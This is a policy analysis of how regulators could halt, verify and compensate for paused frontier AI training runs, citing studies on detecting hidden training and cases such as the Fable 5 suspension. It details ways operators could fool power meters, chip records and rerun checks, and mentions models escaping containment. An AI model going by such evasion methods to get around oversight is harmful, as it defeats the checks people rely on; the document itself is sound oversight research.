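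The inspector needs the power to stop a run without waiting for headquarters, because a model that gets around its containment at night may do most of its damage before anyone there has read a report. The inspector could have the right to order a cutoff through a system like OpenAI's Control Room.

The inspector should have no power to change the criteria. Otherwise, the developer could press for a small change whenever a result came out badly. Headquarters should be able to correct a faulty test within days, rather than at the slow pace of licence amendments at Vogtle. It would have to publish its reasons and could not use a correction to raise a danger level.

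### A rule for the hold on day 29

For the example run, the rule could work like this:

1. Before training, the licence lists 12 criteria for the hold, covering test scores, security, containment and records.
2. If the run meets all 12 and the developer has made no significant change to its plan, the inspector clears the hold alone.
3. Otherwise the inspector refers the decision to headquarters and cannot waive anything.
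4. At any point in the run, the inspector can stop training for up to 72 hours and must give a written reason.
5. Headquarters can end the stop, extend it or attach conditions.

The list of criteria has to be short. If a sound run meets each of the 12 criteria 95 percent of the time, independently, it meets all of them only 54 percent of the time (0.95¹²). Headquarters would then have to decide on almost half of all sound runs. If each referral takes five days with the cluster idle, the average cost is about $14 million per hold.

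As a remedy, the licence could name five essential criteria and let the inspector accept the other seven with a deadline for completion, much as ONR left many minor items open in its decision on the reactor vessel. A sound run would then need a referral 23 percent of the time, at an average cost of about $7 million. The developer would try to get as many criteria as possible onto the list of minor criteria, so headquarters should settle that list before training.

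The power to stop a run also needs limits, because an inspector could otherwise halt it indefinitely by ordering one 72-hour stop after another. The licence could forbid a second stop on the same evidence and allow at most two stops per run that headquarters does not uphold. The developer would then lose at most $36 million from mistaken stops, or 7 percent of the run's cost, if headquarters decided within 72 hours each time.

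### What silence from headquarters should mean

Suppose the inspector stops the run and headquarters has not answered after 72 hours. The law can let training resume or keep it stopped.

If training resumes, a slow decision by headquarters costs the developer at most $18 million, but the stop may achieve nothing. Under the hybrid plan, a score could rise by up to 3 points a day during reinforcement learning, so a model stopped at the warning level of 44 percent could reach the danger level of 50 percent two days after training resumed.

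Each extra week of a stop costs the developer $42 million. If one stop in ten is justified, the extra week is worth it only if it prevents more than $420 million of harm on average in the justified cases. If only one in 50 is justified, the figure rises to $2.1 billion. A stop could plausibly prevent that much harm when a model has escaped containment, but not when a document is missing.

Developers could exploit either rule. If headquarters' silence ends the stop, a developer gains by handing over evidence late and arguing about procedure until the 72 hours are up. One remedy for late evidence is to start the clock only when the inspector confirms that headquarters has it. Headquarters could also favor the developer by not answering. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the NRC had to agree to the later date, so its inspector general had a decision to investigate. If silence extends the stop, the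 developer has more reason to press the inspector not to order one, because a three-day stop could become a three-week one.

In an international system, the default also determines who benefits from a deadlock. A rival state can block a decision to keep the run stopped if the stop continues by default, while the developer's own government can block one to get the run restarted if the stop expires by default. Suppose five states must all agree, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing for reasons unrelated to safety. If they act independently, at least one refuses 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Under majority voting, such refusals would block a decision less than 1 percent of the time. But if the states vote in two blocs, majority voting gives the decision to the larger bloc.

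A better rule would depend on the reason for the stop. Without a decision, a stop would be extended if it was for a containment failure or a score at the warning level, but would end if it was for late paperwork or a small departure from a forecast. An extension would last at most seven days, and a panel of three would have to decide by majority vote within that time. Panel members would be drawn by lot from a standing list, excluding those from the developer's home state and its main rival, and alternates would replace anyone who failed to vote.

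| Test | Silence ends the stop | Silence extends the stop | Default depends on the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the run | 3 days | No limit | 3 days for minor matters, 10 for serious ones |
| Developer's best tactic | Run out the clock | Discourage the inspector from stopping the run | Argue that the matter is minor |
| Who gains from deadlock | Developer's home state | Rival states | Neither for long, if the panel votes |

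The inspector would classify the reason for a stop at the time it happened, and that classification would stand unless headquarters decided to change it, so the developer could not get it changed by delaying. To guard against bias, the panel could adapt the AI Futures Project's suggestion to combine risk estimates from several outside assessors, using the same weights for every company. The panel would have to explain any departure from the combined estimate.

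The panel is the part governments are least likely to accept, because the United States and China would have to let foreign officials decide whether one of their largest companies could continue training. They might agree more readily if the panel could only prolong or end a temporary stop, and only the full board could order a final halt. A national regulator could use the same rule with a panel of its own officials, provided none of them had worked on the run or planned to join the developer.

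## Verifying that a run stayed paused and resumed from the approved checkpoint

Anyone with the power to stop a run also needs a way to find out whether the developer obeyed. After a hold on day 29 of the example run, the developer would have to establish four things:

1. The declared cluster did no training during the hold.
2. Nobody continued training a copy of the model somewhere else.
3. The saved training state did not change.
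4. Training restarted from that state and then followed the approved plan.

Inspectors can measure what a known cluster does and compare files exactly, but showing that no copy is running elsewhere is much harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the problem into checking the computing that a developer declares and ruling out undeclared computing.

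### Whether the declared cluster was training

If the developer switched off the whole cluster during a hold, a power meter would be enough to show that no training took place. But the cheaper plans keep most of the cluster serving customers, so inspectors have to distinguish serving from training.

Serving a model to customers takes only a forward pass, which turns text into predictions. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. These extra phases leave a pattern in the current that a chip draws. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the optimizer update was the most recognisable phase because power dips briefly during it.

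Researchers in one experiment clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single accelerator. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded a chip doing its declared work and then looked for departures from that recording. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the supply of a whole data centre, where the steps of a large training run make the power draw rise and fall about once a second.

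| Study | Tested on | Result | Weakest result when the operator hides training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 chip, 17 models | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip types, up to 8 chips together | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Kimpson | One H200 chip, one small model | All 188 hidden episodes detected, typically within 3 seconds | None detected if the operator corrupts the recording |
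| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of training detected in five-minute periods | 27% of five-minute periods; 87% of runs over a day |

None of the hardware tests used more than eight chips together. On a cluster of 100,000, false alarms matter as much as misses. Rahman and Tajdari's method wrongly flagged about 3 percent of ordinary non-training work, which on that cluster would mean about 3,000 accelerators at any time. Inspectors could still watch the total number of flags. If 5,000 accelerators were secretly training and the method caught only 43 percent of them, the total would rise from about 3,000 to about 5,000. Inspectors could notice that rise if the total were usually steady, but a new kind of customer work could also change it.

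Hiding the training also slows it down. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. In the data-centre simulations, the most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step so much that the rhythm disappeared. In a small trial, training with the strongest form of this disguise needed 93 percent more data to reach the same result, so a developer that used it through a seven-day hold would gain about 3.6 days of progress. But 25 of the 200 simulated runs would have gone undetected no matter how long the meter ran. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that energy storage between the chips and the meter could flatten the rhythm without slowing training.

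Some legitimate work can produce a pattern of activity similar to training, such as processing documents in bulk or running groups of servers that only process customers' prompts. The evaluators' test branch is also a training run, so the developer should build it on a separately metered part of the cluster.

The recording of declared work is another weak point. Kimpson used 340 five-second samples of honest work to set the alarm level. Adding 18 samples of training, or 90 seconds, stopped the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training. It still flagged undisguised training and raised no extra alarms on honest work, so inspectors would have had no sign of the problem. Inspectors should therefore control the software that runs during the recording.

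### How much work an energy reading can hide

Energy use limits how much hidden work a cluster could have done, but only loosely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that the energy per operation depends on the voltage, the number format and the data, all of which the operator controls. The most hidden work that fits a given reading is

hidden work = ((r₁ − r₀) × declared work + spare overhead energy) / r₂

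Here r₁ and r₀ are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly use, and r₂ is the least energy a hidden one could use. The hidden work must also fit into the machine time left over.

Suppose serving customers takes up half the cluster's capacity, each declared operation could use between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, each hidden operation uses 0.8, and there is no spare overhead energy. If the operator serves customers using 0.8 units per operation while inspectors allow for 1.2, the hidden work could reach (0.4 × 50) / 0.8 = 25 percent of capacity.

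On Nvidia A100 chips, a disguised schedule could hide work equal to at least 41 percent of capacity. The bound fell to 5.9 percent in the best case for inspectors, where they could rerun the declared work under the conditions they had observed. If the same fractions applied to the example cluster, a seven-day hold could hide 2.9 days of full-capacity work in the first case and 10 hours in the second.

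An idle cluster is easier to check than a busy one because the first part of the formula disappears when there is no declared work, but it also costs the developer far more.

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between serving and training less useful. In much of it, the model attempts tasks, which uses the chips in the same way as serving customers. A developer could generate millions of attempts during the hold, while the meters correctly showed no training, and later train on the good ones. The AI Futures Project counts this stockpiling among the biggest pitfalls of a pause. For rules that reserve computing for outside customers, it suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from customers' use. A licence could also require that any data used after the hold either have a hash lodged before the hold or come from the resumed run.

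### Restricted links and records from the chips

Inspectors could also limit the bandwidth between groups of chips during a hold. In ordinary large-scale training, groups of accelerators combine their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with one trillion parameters, each group has to send about 2 terabytes of 16-bit numbers. If each group of 64 accelerators had only a 10-gigabit-per-second link to the others, this would take about 27 minutes, while a normal training step takes about 20 seconds. The model could still serve customers almost as usual, because their text needs far less bandwidth.

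Each group of chips could still fine-tune a model on its own, and some training methods exchange data less often or compress it. Inspectors would also have to check that nobody had reconnected the cables. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests restricted links for chips exempt from his main monitoring scheme, but does not specify how inspectors would check the wiring afterwards.

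His main scheme relies on records from the chips. At random moments, firmware (low-level software on the chip) would save a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory and compute their hash. The chip would either store the hash where its owner could not change it or sign it and send it to a trusted server. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, read the hashes and look for physical tampering. For each hash, the developer would have to show which training run had produced the weights.

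A hold makes this check simpler, because serving a model does not change its weights. Each hash should match part of a model on an approved list, while training would keep producing hashes that match nothing on it. Suppose a share q of the chips is secretly training, and each chip saves f copies a day on average. If inspectors examine n chips after t days, their chance of finding at least one copy from the secret training is

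1 − (1 − q × (1 − e^(−f × t)))^n

If 5 percent of the chips train through a seven-day hold and each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, inspectors must examine 91 chips to have a 90 percent chance of catching the developer. If each chip saves one copy a day, they need to examine only 45.

This works only if the owner cannot disable or deceive the firmware. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, so inspectors would have to check the chips for signs of tampering. The firmware must also find the weights in memory, and different programs store them in different places. Many existing chips lack the necessary security features. Rahman and Tajdari's method has a similar weakness, because an owner who controls the machine could falsify the readings unless the hardware prevents it.

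### Whether a copy continued elsewhere

The 14-terabyte training state of a one-trillion-parameter model takes about three hours to send over a 10-gigabit line, and the 2 terabytes of weights fit on a portable drive. Monitoring that starts on day 29 would miss a copy taken days before the hold, perhaps as a routine backup, so the developer needs to record every copy from the first day of the run.

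*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would hash and timestamp all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. If inspectors later asked about a large transfer, the developer would have to produce data matching the hashes and show which declared work it belonged to. The gateway is still a schematic design, and it would not reveal a hidden data centre or a drive carried out of the building.

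Suppose a copy reaches a hidden site with 5,000 accelerators of the same kind. During a 30-day hold, the site could do at most

5,000 / 100,000 × 30 = 1.5 days

of the full cluster's work. That is about 5 × 10^24 operations, or 1.7 percent of the whole run. In a seven-day hold, it would gain about eight hours.

Even 1.5 days can matter if the hidden site concentrates on one ability. At 3 points a day, the fastest growth the hybrid plan assumes, the site could add 4.5 points to a hacking score, most of the 6-point gap between the warning and danger levels during reinforcement learning. The developer could use the improved copy separately, without putting it back into the official run, and the original training state would still pass every check.

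A hidden site with 5,000 accelerators would draw about 5.5 megawatts if each used 1.1 kilowatts. Scher and colleagues propose looking for hidden chips by combining supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Shavit proposes registering each chip when it leaves the factory and having inspectors ask to see a random sample. If an owner had moved 5,000 of its 100,000 registered chips to a hidden site, a sample of 45 would have about a 90 percent chance of including at least one of the missing chips. This method would not detect chips that were never registered.

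### Fixing the saved state before the hold

Before the hold begins, the developer should lodge a hash of the whole training state:

| Part of the training state | What the developer could otherwise change |
|---|---|
| Weights | Resume a different model from the one evaluators tested |
| Optimizer values | Alter the direction and size of the next updates |
| Remaining data and its order | Add hacking exercises or repeat useful material |
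| Random seeds | Try several and keep the one with the best result |
| Code and settings | Change the learning rate or the training method |

With a standard 256-bit hash, the chance that an altered file would match by accident is about 1 in 10^77. Many machines can each hash part of the 14 terabytes at the same time. Software then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one short fingerprint remains. This structure, called a hash tree, lets the developer show that one file belonged to the sealed state without revealing the others. A seed is short enough for someone to guess and test against its hash, so the developer should add a long random number to it before hashing.

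The evaluators' copy must start from the same weights as the sealed state. Otherwise the developer could submit a weak model for testing and resume training a strong one, with a valid hash for each.

The hash also doesn't show where the state came from. A developer could seal the checkpoint from day 20, present it as the one from day 29 and keep the stronger model for itself. To prevent this, the developer should lodge hashes regularly from the start of the run, so that inspectors can check the training that led up to the hold.

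### Rerunning parts of the resumed run

When training restarts, a matching hash shows that the developer still has the approved state, but not that the run resumed from it. Inspectors can check this by repeating some of the training. The basic method comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021), which was designed to help people prove that they had trained a particular model. The developer keeps the data, settings and regular checkpoints. An inspector loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares the result with the saved checkpoint.

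Two honest runs rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. The inspector therefore accepts the segment if

‖W − W′‖ < ε

Here W is the developer's weights at the end of the segment, W′ is the inspector's, and ε is the tolerance. The double bars mean the distance between the two sets of weights, calculated by squaring the difference for every weight, adding the squares and taking the square root.

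Suppose honest reruns differ by up to 0.8, so the inspector sets the tolerance at 1. A change in the data that moves the weights by 5 would fail, but one that moves them by 0.1 would probably pass. Each rerun starts from a checkpoint the developer supplied, so small changes can add up. If 100 segments each moved the weights by 0.1 in the same direction, the total would be 10, ten times the tolerance, even if every rerun passed.

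Shavit notes that later papers constructed false records that passed proof-of-learning's original checks. *Proof-of-Learning* was mainly concerned with fakes that took less computing than real training. A developer hiding a violation is a more capable cheat, because it knows the true record and may be willing to use more computing than the original run to disguise it. Shavit calls the stronger proof needed here "Proof-of-Training-Transcript" and leaves a secure, efficient method as an open problem.

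*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds two checks. First, the developer commits to a random seed before training, so it cannot choose one later to support a false record. Second, inspectors test whether a checkpoint does unusually well on data it has supposedly just seen, because models briefly memorise recent training data. In experiments, the checks caught all the attacks then known from research on proof-of-learning. Inspectors need a copy of the data to run the second check, so it is better at exposing data the developer falsely claims to have used than data it used secretly.

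Inspectors cannot rerun everything, so they choose segments at random after the developer has lodged its hashes. If the developer altered 10 of 1,000 segments and inspectors rerun 100, the chance that they miss all 10 is

900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.35

They therefore find at least one about 65 percent of the time, assuming that a rerun always exposes an altered segment.

| Altered segments out of 1,000 | Found with 100 reruns | Found with 200 reruns |
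|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 65% | 89% |
| 50 | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

The first row is the most worrying when small changes can have large effects. After day 29, the example run has 61 days left, so each segment lasts about 88 minutes and contains about 2 × 10^23 operations. A developer could train the model extensively on hacking within one segment and would usually escape detection.

The developer might also need to falsify only one segment to swap in a copy trained elsewhere. But if the copy had gained 1.5 days of training, the weights would change about as much in that segment as they normally do in 25. Inspectors can look for such jumps between all neighbouring checkpoints without rerunning anything. The developer could avoid a jump by spreading the change over many segments, but random reruns would then be more likely to catch a false one. Inspectors should also rerun the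 first segment after every hold.

### The cost of checking and the limits of reruns

Rerunning 100 of the 1,000 segments would take a tenth of the remaining compute, worth about $37 million. Developers would probably want this done in a secure cluster that both sides trust, so that their data and weights do not leak. A neutral cluster with 1,000 accelerators would need 610 days to rerun the 100 segments.

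Shorter segments make checking faster, because the chance of detection depends mainly on the share of segments altered and the number of reruns. If inspectors divided the same 61 days into 100,000 segments of 53 seconds, 100 reruns would still have a 63 percent chance of catching a developer that had altered 1 percent of them. The neutral cluster could finish those reruns in about six days.

Saving 14 terabytes every 53 seconds for 61 days would fill 1.4 million terabytes. The developer could instead keep only the last hour's states, about 1,000 terabytes, and lodge their hashes. Inspectors would choose a segment from that hour before the developer deleted the rest. They could not announce the choice beforehand, because the developer could then follow the plan for only those 53 seconds.

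AFTUNE, the method in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), reduces the work of checking by dividing the model as well as the run. During fine-tuning, it saves the values passed between blocks of layers and commits their hashes to the client. The client can later check selected layers and training steps without repeating the whole calculation.

Reinforcement learning is harder to check. A developer can list its pretraining data in advance, but the model creates much of its reinforcement-learning data as it attempts tasks. Shavit says it is unclear how to extend advance commitments to this kind of training. Inspectors could replay the recorded attempts and check the resulting updates, but they would also need to know that the model had made those attempts and that the developer had not left any out. In the hybrid plan, this difficulty affects the last 20 days of the run.

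Reruns also can't show what people learned during the hold. Engineers can study the evaluators' results, run small permitted experiments and work out a better training method. The AI Futures Project expects people to keep making models more efficient to run even during a full pause. Inspectors may be able to keep a new method out of the current run by checking the run's code, but they cannot stop staff from using the method in the next run.

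### A domestic company and a state that controls the site

A government checking one of its own companies can demand records, search buildings and prosecute people who lie, but a state that controls the site can use the same powers to protect a violation.

| Evidence | Domestic company | State that controls the site |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings | The electricity supplier can confirm them | Inspectors need their own sealed meters |
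| Chip records | Signed firmware and spot checks may be enough | The state may tamper with chips or pressure their maker |
| Reruns | The regulator can use a secure national cluster | Both sides must trust the cluster |
| Staff | The law can protect and reward whistleblowers | Whistleblowers may face prison |
| Hidden sites | Officials can use search warrants and purchase records | Inspectors depend on intelligence and access the state may refuse |

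If 20 people must know about a hidden run, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. If fear of punishment cut each person's chance to 1 percent, the chance of at least one report would fall to 18 percent.

Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could monitor ten million chips worldwide well enough to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. His scheme would still need secure chips and a trusted place to check training records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls shared computing infrastructure of this kind "a tall order". Like Belfield, it predicts that better algorithms and distributed training will weaken many other checks.

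Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that a failure in one does not hide a violation. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and outside sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually use all six, but expect that determined cheats could get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress in building and testing them.

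A domestic regulator could start with meters, lodged hashes and a small number of reruns, backed by the threat of prosecution. In the near future, verifying a hold between rival states would depend much more on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

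## When a run is halted: appeal, compensation and liability

Once inspectors have confirmed that a run has stopped, someone has to decide what happens to the unfinished model and who pays for the delay. Suppose the reviewing body halts the example run on day 59, because a hacking score has risen faster than the licence allows. The developer has already used $354 million of accelerator time. The halt can end in four ways:

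| Outcome | What the developer does | Cost in the example run |
|---|---|---|
| More evidence | Runs further tests or explains a result | $6 million a day if the cluster is idle |
| Conditions | Improves security or containment, then resumes | The same, for as long as the work takes |
| Rollback to day 29 | Returns to the last cleared state and trains again | 30 days of training, or $180 million |
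| Termination | Ends the run for good | Most of the $354 million |

A reviewer can always think of another question, so a demand for more evidence is the easiest option to abuse, though it seems the mildest. The body should have to list its questions when it orders the halt, and add more only if the answers raise them. A rollback helps only if the developer changes some part of the training it did after day 29, such as the batch of hacking exercises it added. If it trains on the same data again, the same ability will probably come back.

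### Who keeps the unfinished model

During a short halt, the developer can keep the encrypted training state, but it should not hold the key alone.

Two parties can share control by splitting the key. If the key is a number k, a trusted device picks a random number a of the same length for the developer and gives the reviewing body

b = k ⊕ a

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Combining the two shares with ⊕ recovers the key k, but neither share alone reveals anything about it. The device must then erase the key, and the arrangement is pointless if an unencrypted copy exists elsewhere.

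If there are only two shares and both are needed to open the files, the reviewing body could in effect destroy the model by refusing to hand over its share. A court could hold a third share, with any two of the three enough to open them. If each holder has an independent 5 percent chance of losing its share, the risk of losing the model falls from about 10 percent to 0.7 percent. But the risk of theft rises slightly. If a thief has a 5 percent chance of stealing each share, the chance of stealing at least two rises from 0.25 percent to 0.7 percent.

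Deleting a halted model gives the best protection against theft, provided that no copy survives, but no appeal can reverse it. American drug law delays the equivalent step. A company can keep its stock of a drug while a trial is on hold. It must dispose of unused supplies if the FDA ends the application or makes it inactive, which the FDA may do once all trials under it have been on hold for a year. A reviewing body could similarly seal a model at once, split the key after a week, and order deletion only after the time for appeals has passed. It should keep the hashes and test records because a court may need them.

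### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The nearest AI case concerned two released models rather than a training run. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

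*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a dangerous jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

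The order's legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs an export licence. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. It is doubtful that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, because the user never receives the weights or the source code. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible but notes that export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software.

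Export law would fit a training run even less well, since a company exports nothing by training a model inside the United States. Commerce might be able to keep foreign employees away from the weights, but Rozenshtein warns that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Any order halting a run should therefore exempt repair work.

Commerce approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and withdrew the whole order on 30 June. Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days, which fits the date of the withdrawal, while De Mooy counts 19, which fits the date users regained access.

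By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government early access to some future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It presents these commitments as its own proposals, partly based on earlier work. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy Commerce. A developer losing $6 million a day could hardly refuse such requests, so the law should limit the conditions for lifting a halt to those that address the fault that caused it.

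Anthropic could apparently have appealed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* sets out the procedure for appealing export decisions, and its list of exclusions does not include "is informed" letters. A company has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who runs the bureau. He must decide within "a reasonable time", and his decision is final. The order stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it. Anthropic's two statements describe work with the government to restore access but mention no appeal.

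The letter also needed no approval from outside Commerce. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that such letters do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences (S&P Global, 2026).

Going to court was also difficult. The U.S. Code exempts export controls from the main statute on judicial review of agency decisions, though a company can still argue that an agency exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, tried this on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which its platform depended on. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

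For reviews of finished models, De Mooy wants the government to choose from a fixed list of outcomes, explain its evidence in writing, specify how the developer can get a restriction lifted, and allow an appeal to a different authority. These protections would suit a halted training run too, although a halt would hurt far fewer customers because nobody outside the company depends on a model still in training.

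### How quickly an appeal loses its value

An AI developer that wins an appeal after one year may be left with a model nobody wants, unlike a landowner, who still has the land even if the appeal takes five years.

Suppose the developer of the example run is 120 days ahead of its rivals, about the gap Epoch AI found between the best closed and open models, and that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite. After t years, a rival could match the $354 million checkpoint from day 59 for $354 / 3^t million.

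| Time until the developer wins | Lead remaining | Cost for a rival to match the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 110 days | $344 million |
| 30 days | 90 days | $323 million |
| 180 days | None | $206 million |
| 1 year | None | $118 million |

If the cluster stood idle for 180 days, the wait would cost $1.08 billion, twice the price of the whole run. Most developers would accept the reviewing body's terms long before then, even if they had a strong case.

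### Appeals over drugs, reactors and the seabed

The FDA can order a clinical hold by telephone, but under 21 CFR 312.42 (eCFR) it must first try to resolve the problem with the company, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. It must explain the hold in writing within 30 days. Once the company sends a complete response to the problems identified, the FDA has 30 days to answer with reasons. *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds* (1998) added the deadline for the FDA's answer.

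If the FDA misses the deadline, the trial stays stopped, whereas a first trial may begin if the agency does not respond. The FDA can continue a hold if the company's response reveals new problems. A company that disagrees can ask the agency to reconsider.

These deadlines are too long for a training run. If the FDA took 30 days to explain a hold, the company took 10 to respond and the FDA took another 30 to answer, the hold would last 70 days. A halt of that length would cost the example run $420 million. But the FDA can limit a hold to part of a trial programme, which would be useful for AI. A reviewing body could stop reinforcement learning, for example, while allowing tests and repairs.

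The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can make an order take effect immediately if it finds that public health or safety requires it. Under 10 CFR 2.202, the company normally has 20 days to answer and request a hearing. It can also ask the presiding officer to lift the immediate effect before the full hearing. NRC staff have five days to reply, and the officer must then decide quickly. The order stays in force if there is adequate evidence for it, which is a lower standard than proof that the NRC was right.

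The rest of the process can take years. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered the plant's undamaged first reactor to stay shut, and it did not restart until October 1985. A company can survive a wait that long for a plant that will run for decades, but not for a frontier model.

An international example is the Law of the Sea Convention, under which the International Seabed Authority grants contracts for exploration and mining on the deep seabed outside national waters. The Authority's council can order a contractor to suspend work to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. Under the exploration rules, the secretary-general can impose temporary measures while the council decides, for up to 90 days, which would cover the whole example run.

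The Authority has less freedom when it suspends or ends a contract as a punishment. It must show serious, persistent and wilful violations despite warnings, or defiance of a binding ruling, and it must give the contractor a chance to go to court before the penalty takes effect. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, a panel of 11 judges from the convention's tribunal, hears such cases. The chamber can decide whether the Authority broke the rules but cannot replace the Authority's judgement with its own. Commercial mining under these rules had not begun by 2025, so they have been little tested in practice.

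| Order | Can it stop work at once? | Who hears a challenge? | Deadline for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold | Yes | The FDA itself at first | 30 days after a complete response |
| Urgent nuclear order | Yes | A presiding officer or board within the NRC | No fixed date for the full hearing |
| Seabed emergency order | Yes | Seabed Disputes Chamber | No fixed date |
| June 2026 export order | Yes | The head of the bureau that issued it | "A reasonable time" |

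All four stop the work first and hear arguments later. A training run needs the same order but shorter deadlines. The reviewing body could give written reasons within 24 hours, and judges with technical advisers, none of them involved in the halt, could decide within ten days whether to uphold it. The run would stay stopped until they decided, at a cost of up to $60 million. A slower hearing could settle compensation afterwards, since compensation is still useful if paid late.

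### What courts have awarded for stopping lawful work

An AI developer whose training run is temporarily halted is unlikely to win compensation under American property law. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners challenged two building bans around Lake Tahoe that lasted 32 months in total. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that a temporary ban does not automatically entitle owners to payment. Courts must weigh the circumstances, including the economic loss and what the owners could reasonably have expected. The Court suggested that bans lasting more than a year may deserve special skepticism.

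One of its reasons was that land recovers its value once a ban ends. That is much less true of a checkpoint, as the table of lost leads shows. A developer could therefore argue that even a short halt permanently destroys part of its property. A reviewing body would answer that the developer accepted the hold points when it took the licence.

German utilities did better. In 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, Germany brought forward the closure of reactors whose lives it had extended only months earlier. The Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the law in 2016. But it found that utilities deserved compensation for some of the electricity they could no longer generate, and for investments they had made because of the extension. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.43 billion:

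| Company | Payment |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €880 million |
| EnBW | €80 million |
| E.ON | €42.5 million |

In return, the companies dropped their legal claims, including an international arbitration by Vattenfall. The settlement came ten years after the law and also depended on earlier promises, whereas a staged licence guarantees only the next stage. The closest equivalent would be if a reviewing body cleared the example run to day 70 and then stopped it on day 59 without new evidence.

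E.ON failed to win compensation for a shorter halt. In March 2011, German authorities ordered the country's oldest reactors to close for three months. E.ON later claimed about €380 million, but a court in Hanover rejected the claim in 2016 because the company had not challenged the order at the time. Under such a rule, AI developers would have to appeal against almost every halt to protect their right to compensation.

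### Four ways to pay for a 30-day halt

A 30-day halt of the example run costs $180 million if the whole cluster is idle. If the developer did nothing to cause the halt, the law could deny compensation, require it only when the halt was unlawful, set it by a fixed schedule, or provide it from a fund that all licensed developers pay into.

The table is based on three assumptions. One halt in ten is unlawful. The schedule pays nothing for the first seven days and half the daily cost after that, which for a 30-day halt is 23 × $3 million = $69 million. The fund covers 20 runs of this size each year, two of which are halted for 30 days, and it pays the costs of those halts in full.

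| Rule | Developer's loss after a halt | Who pays the rest |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | $180 million | Nobody |
| Unlawful halts only | $180 million, or nothing if it wins ($162 million on average) | Government: $18 million per halt on average |
| Fixed schedule | $111 million | Government: $69 million |
| Fund | $18 million licence fee | Other developers, through their fees |

If developers are not compensated for a halt, they have the strongest reason to avoid one, either by being careful or by hiding bad results. Reviewers can stop a safe run without bearing any of the loss. The rule is also hardest on start-ups, which may not survive the loss.

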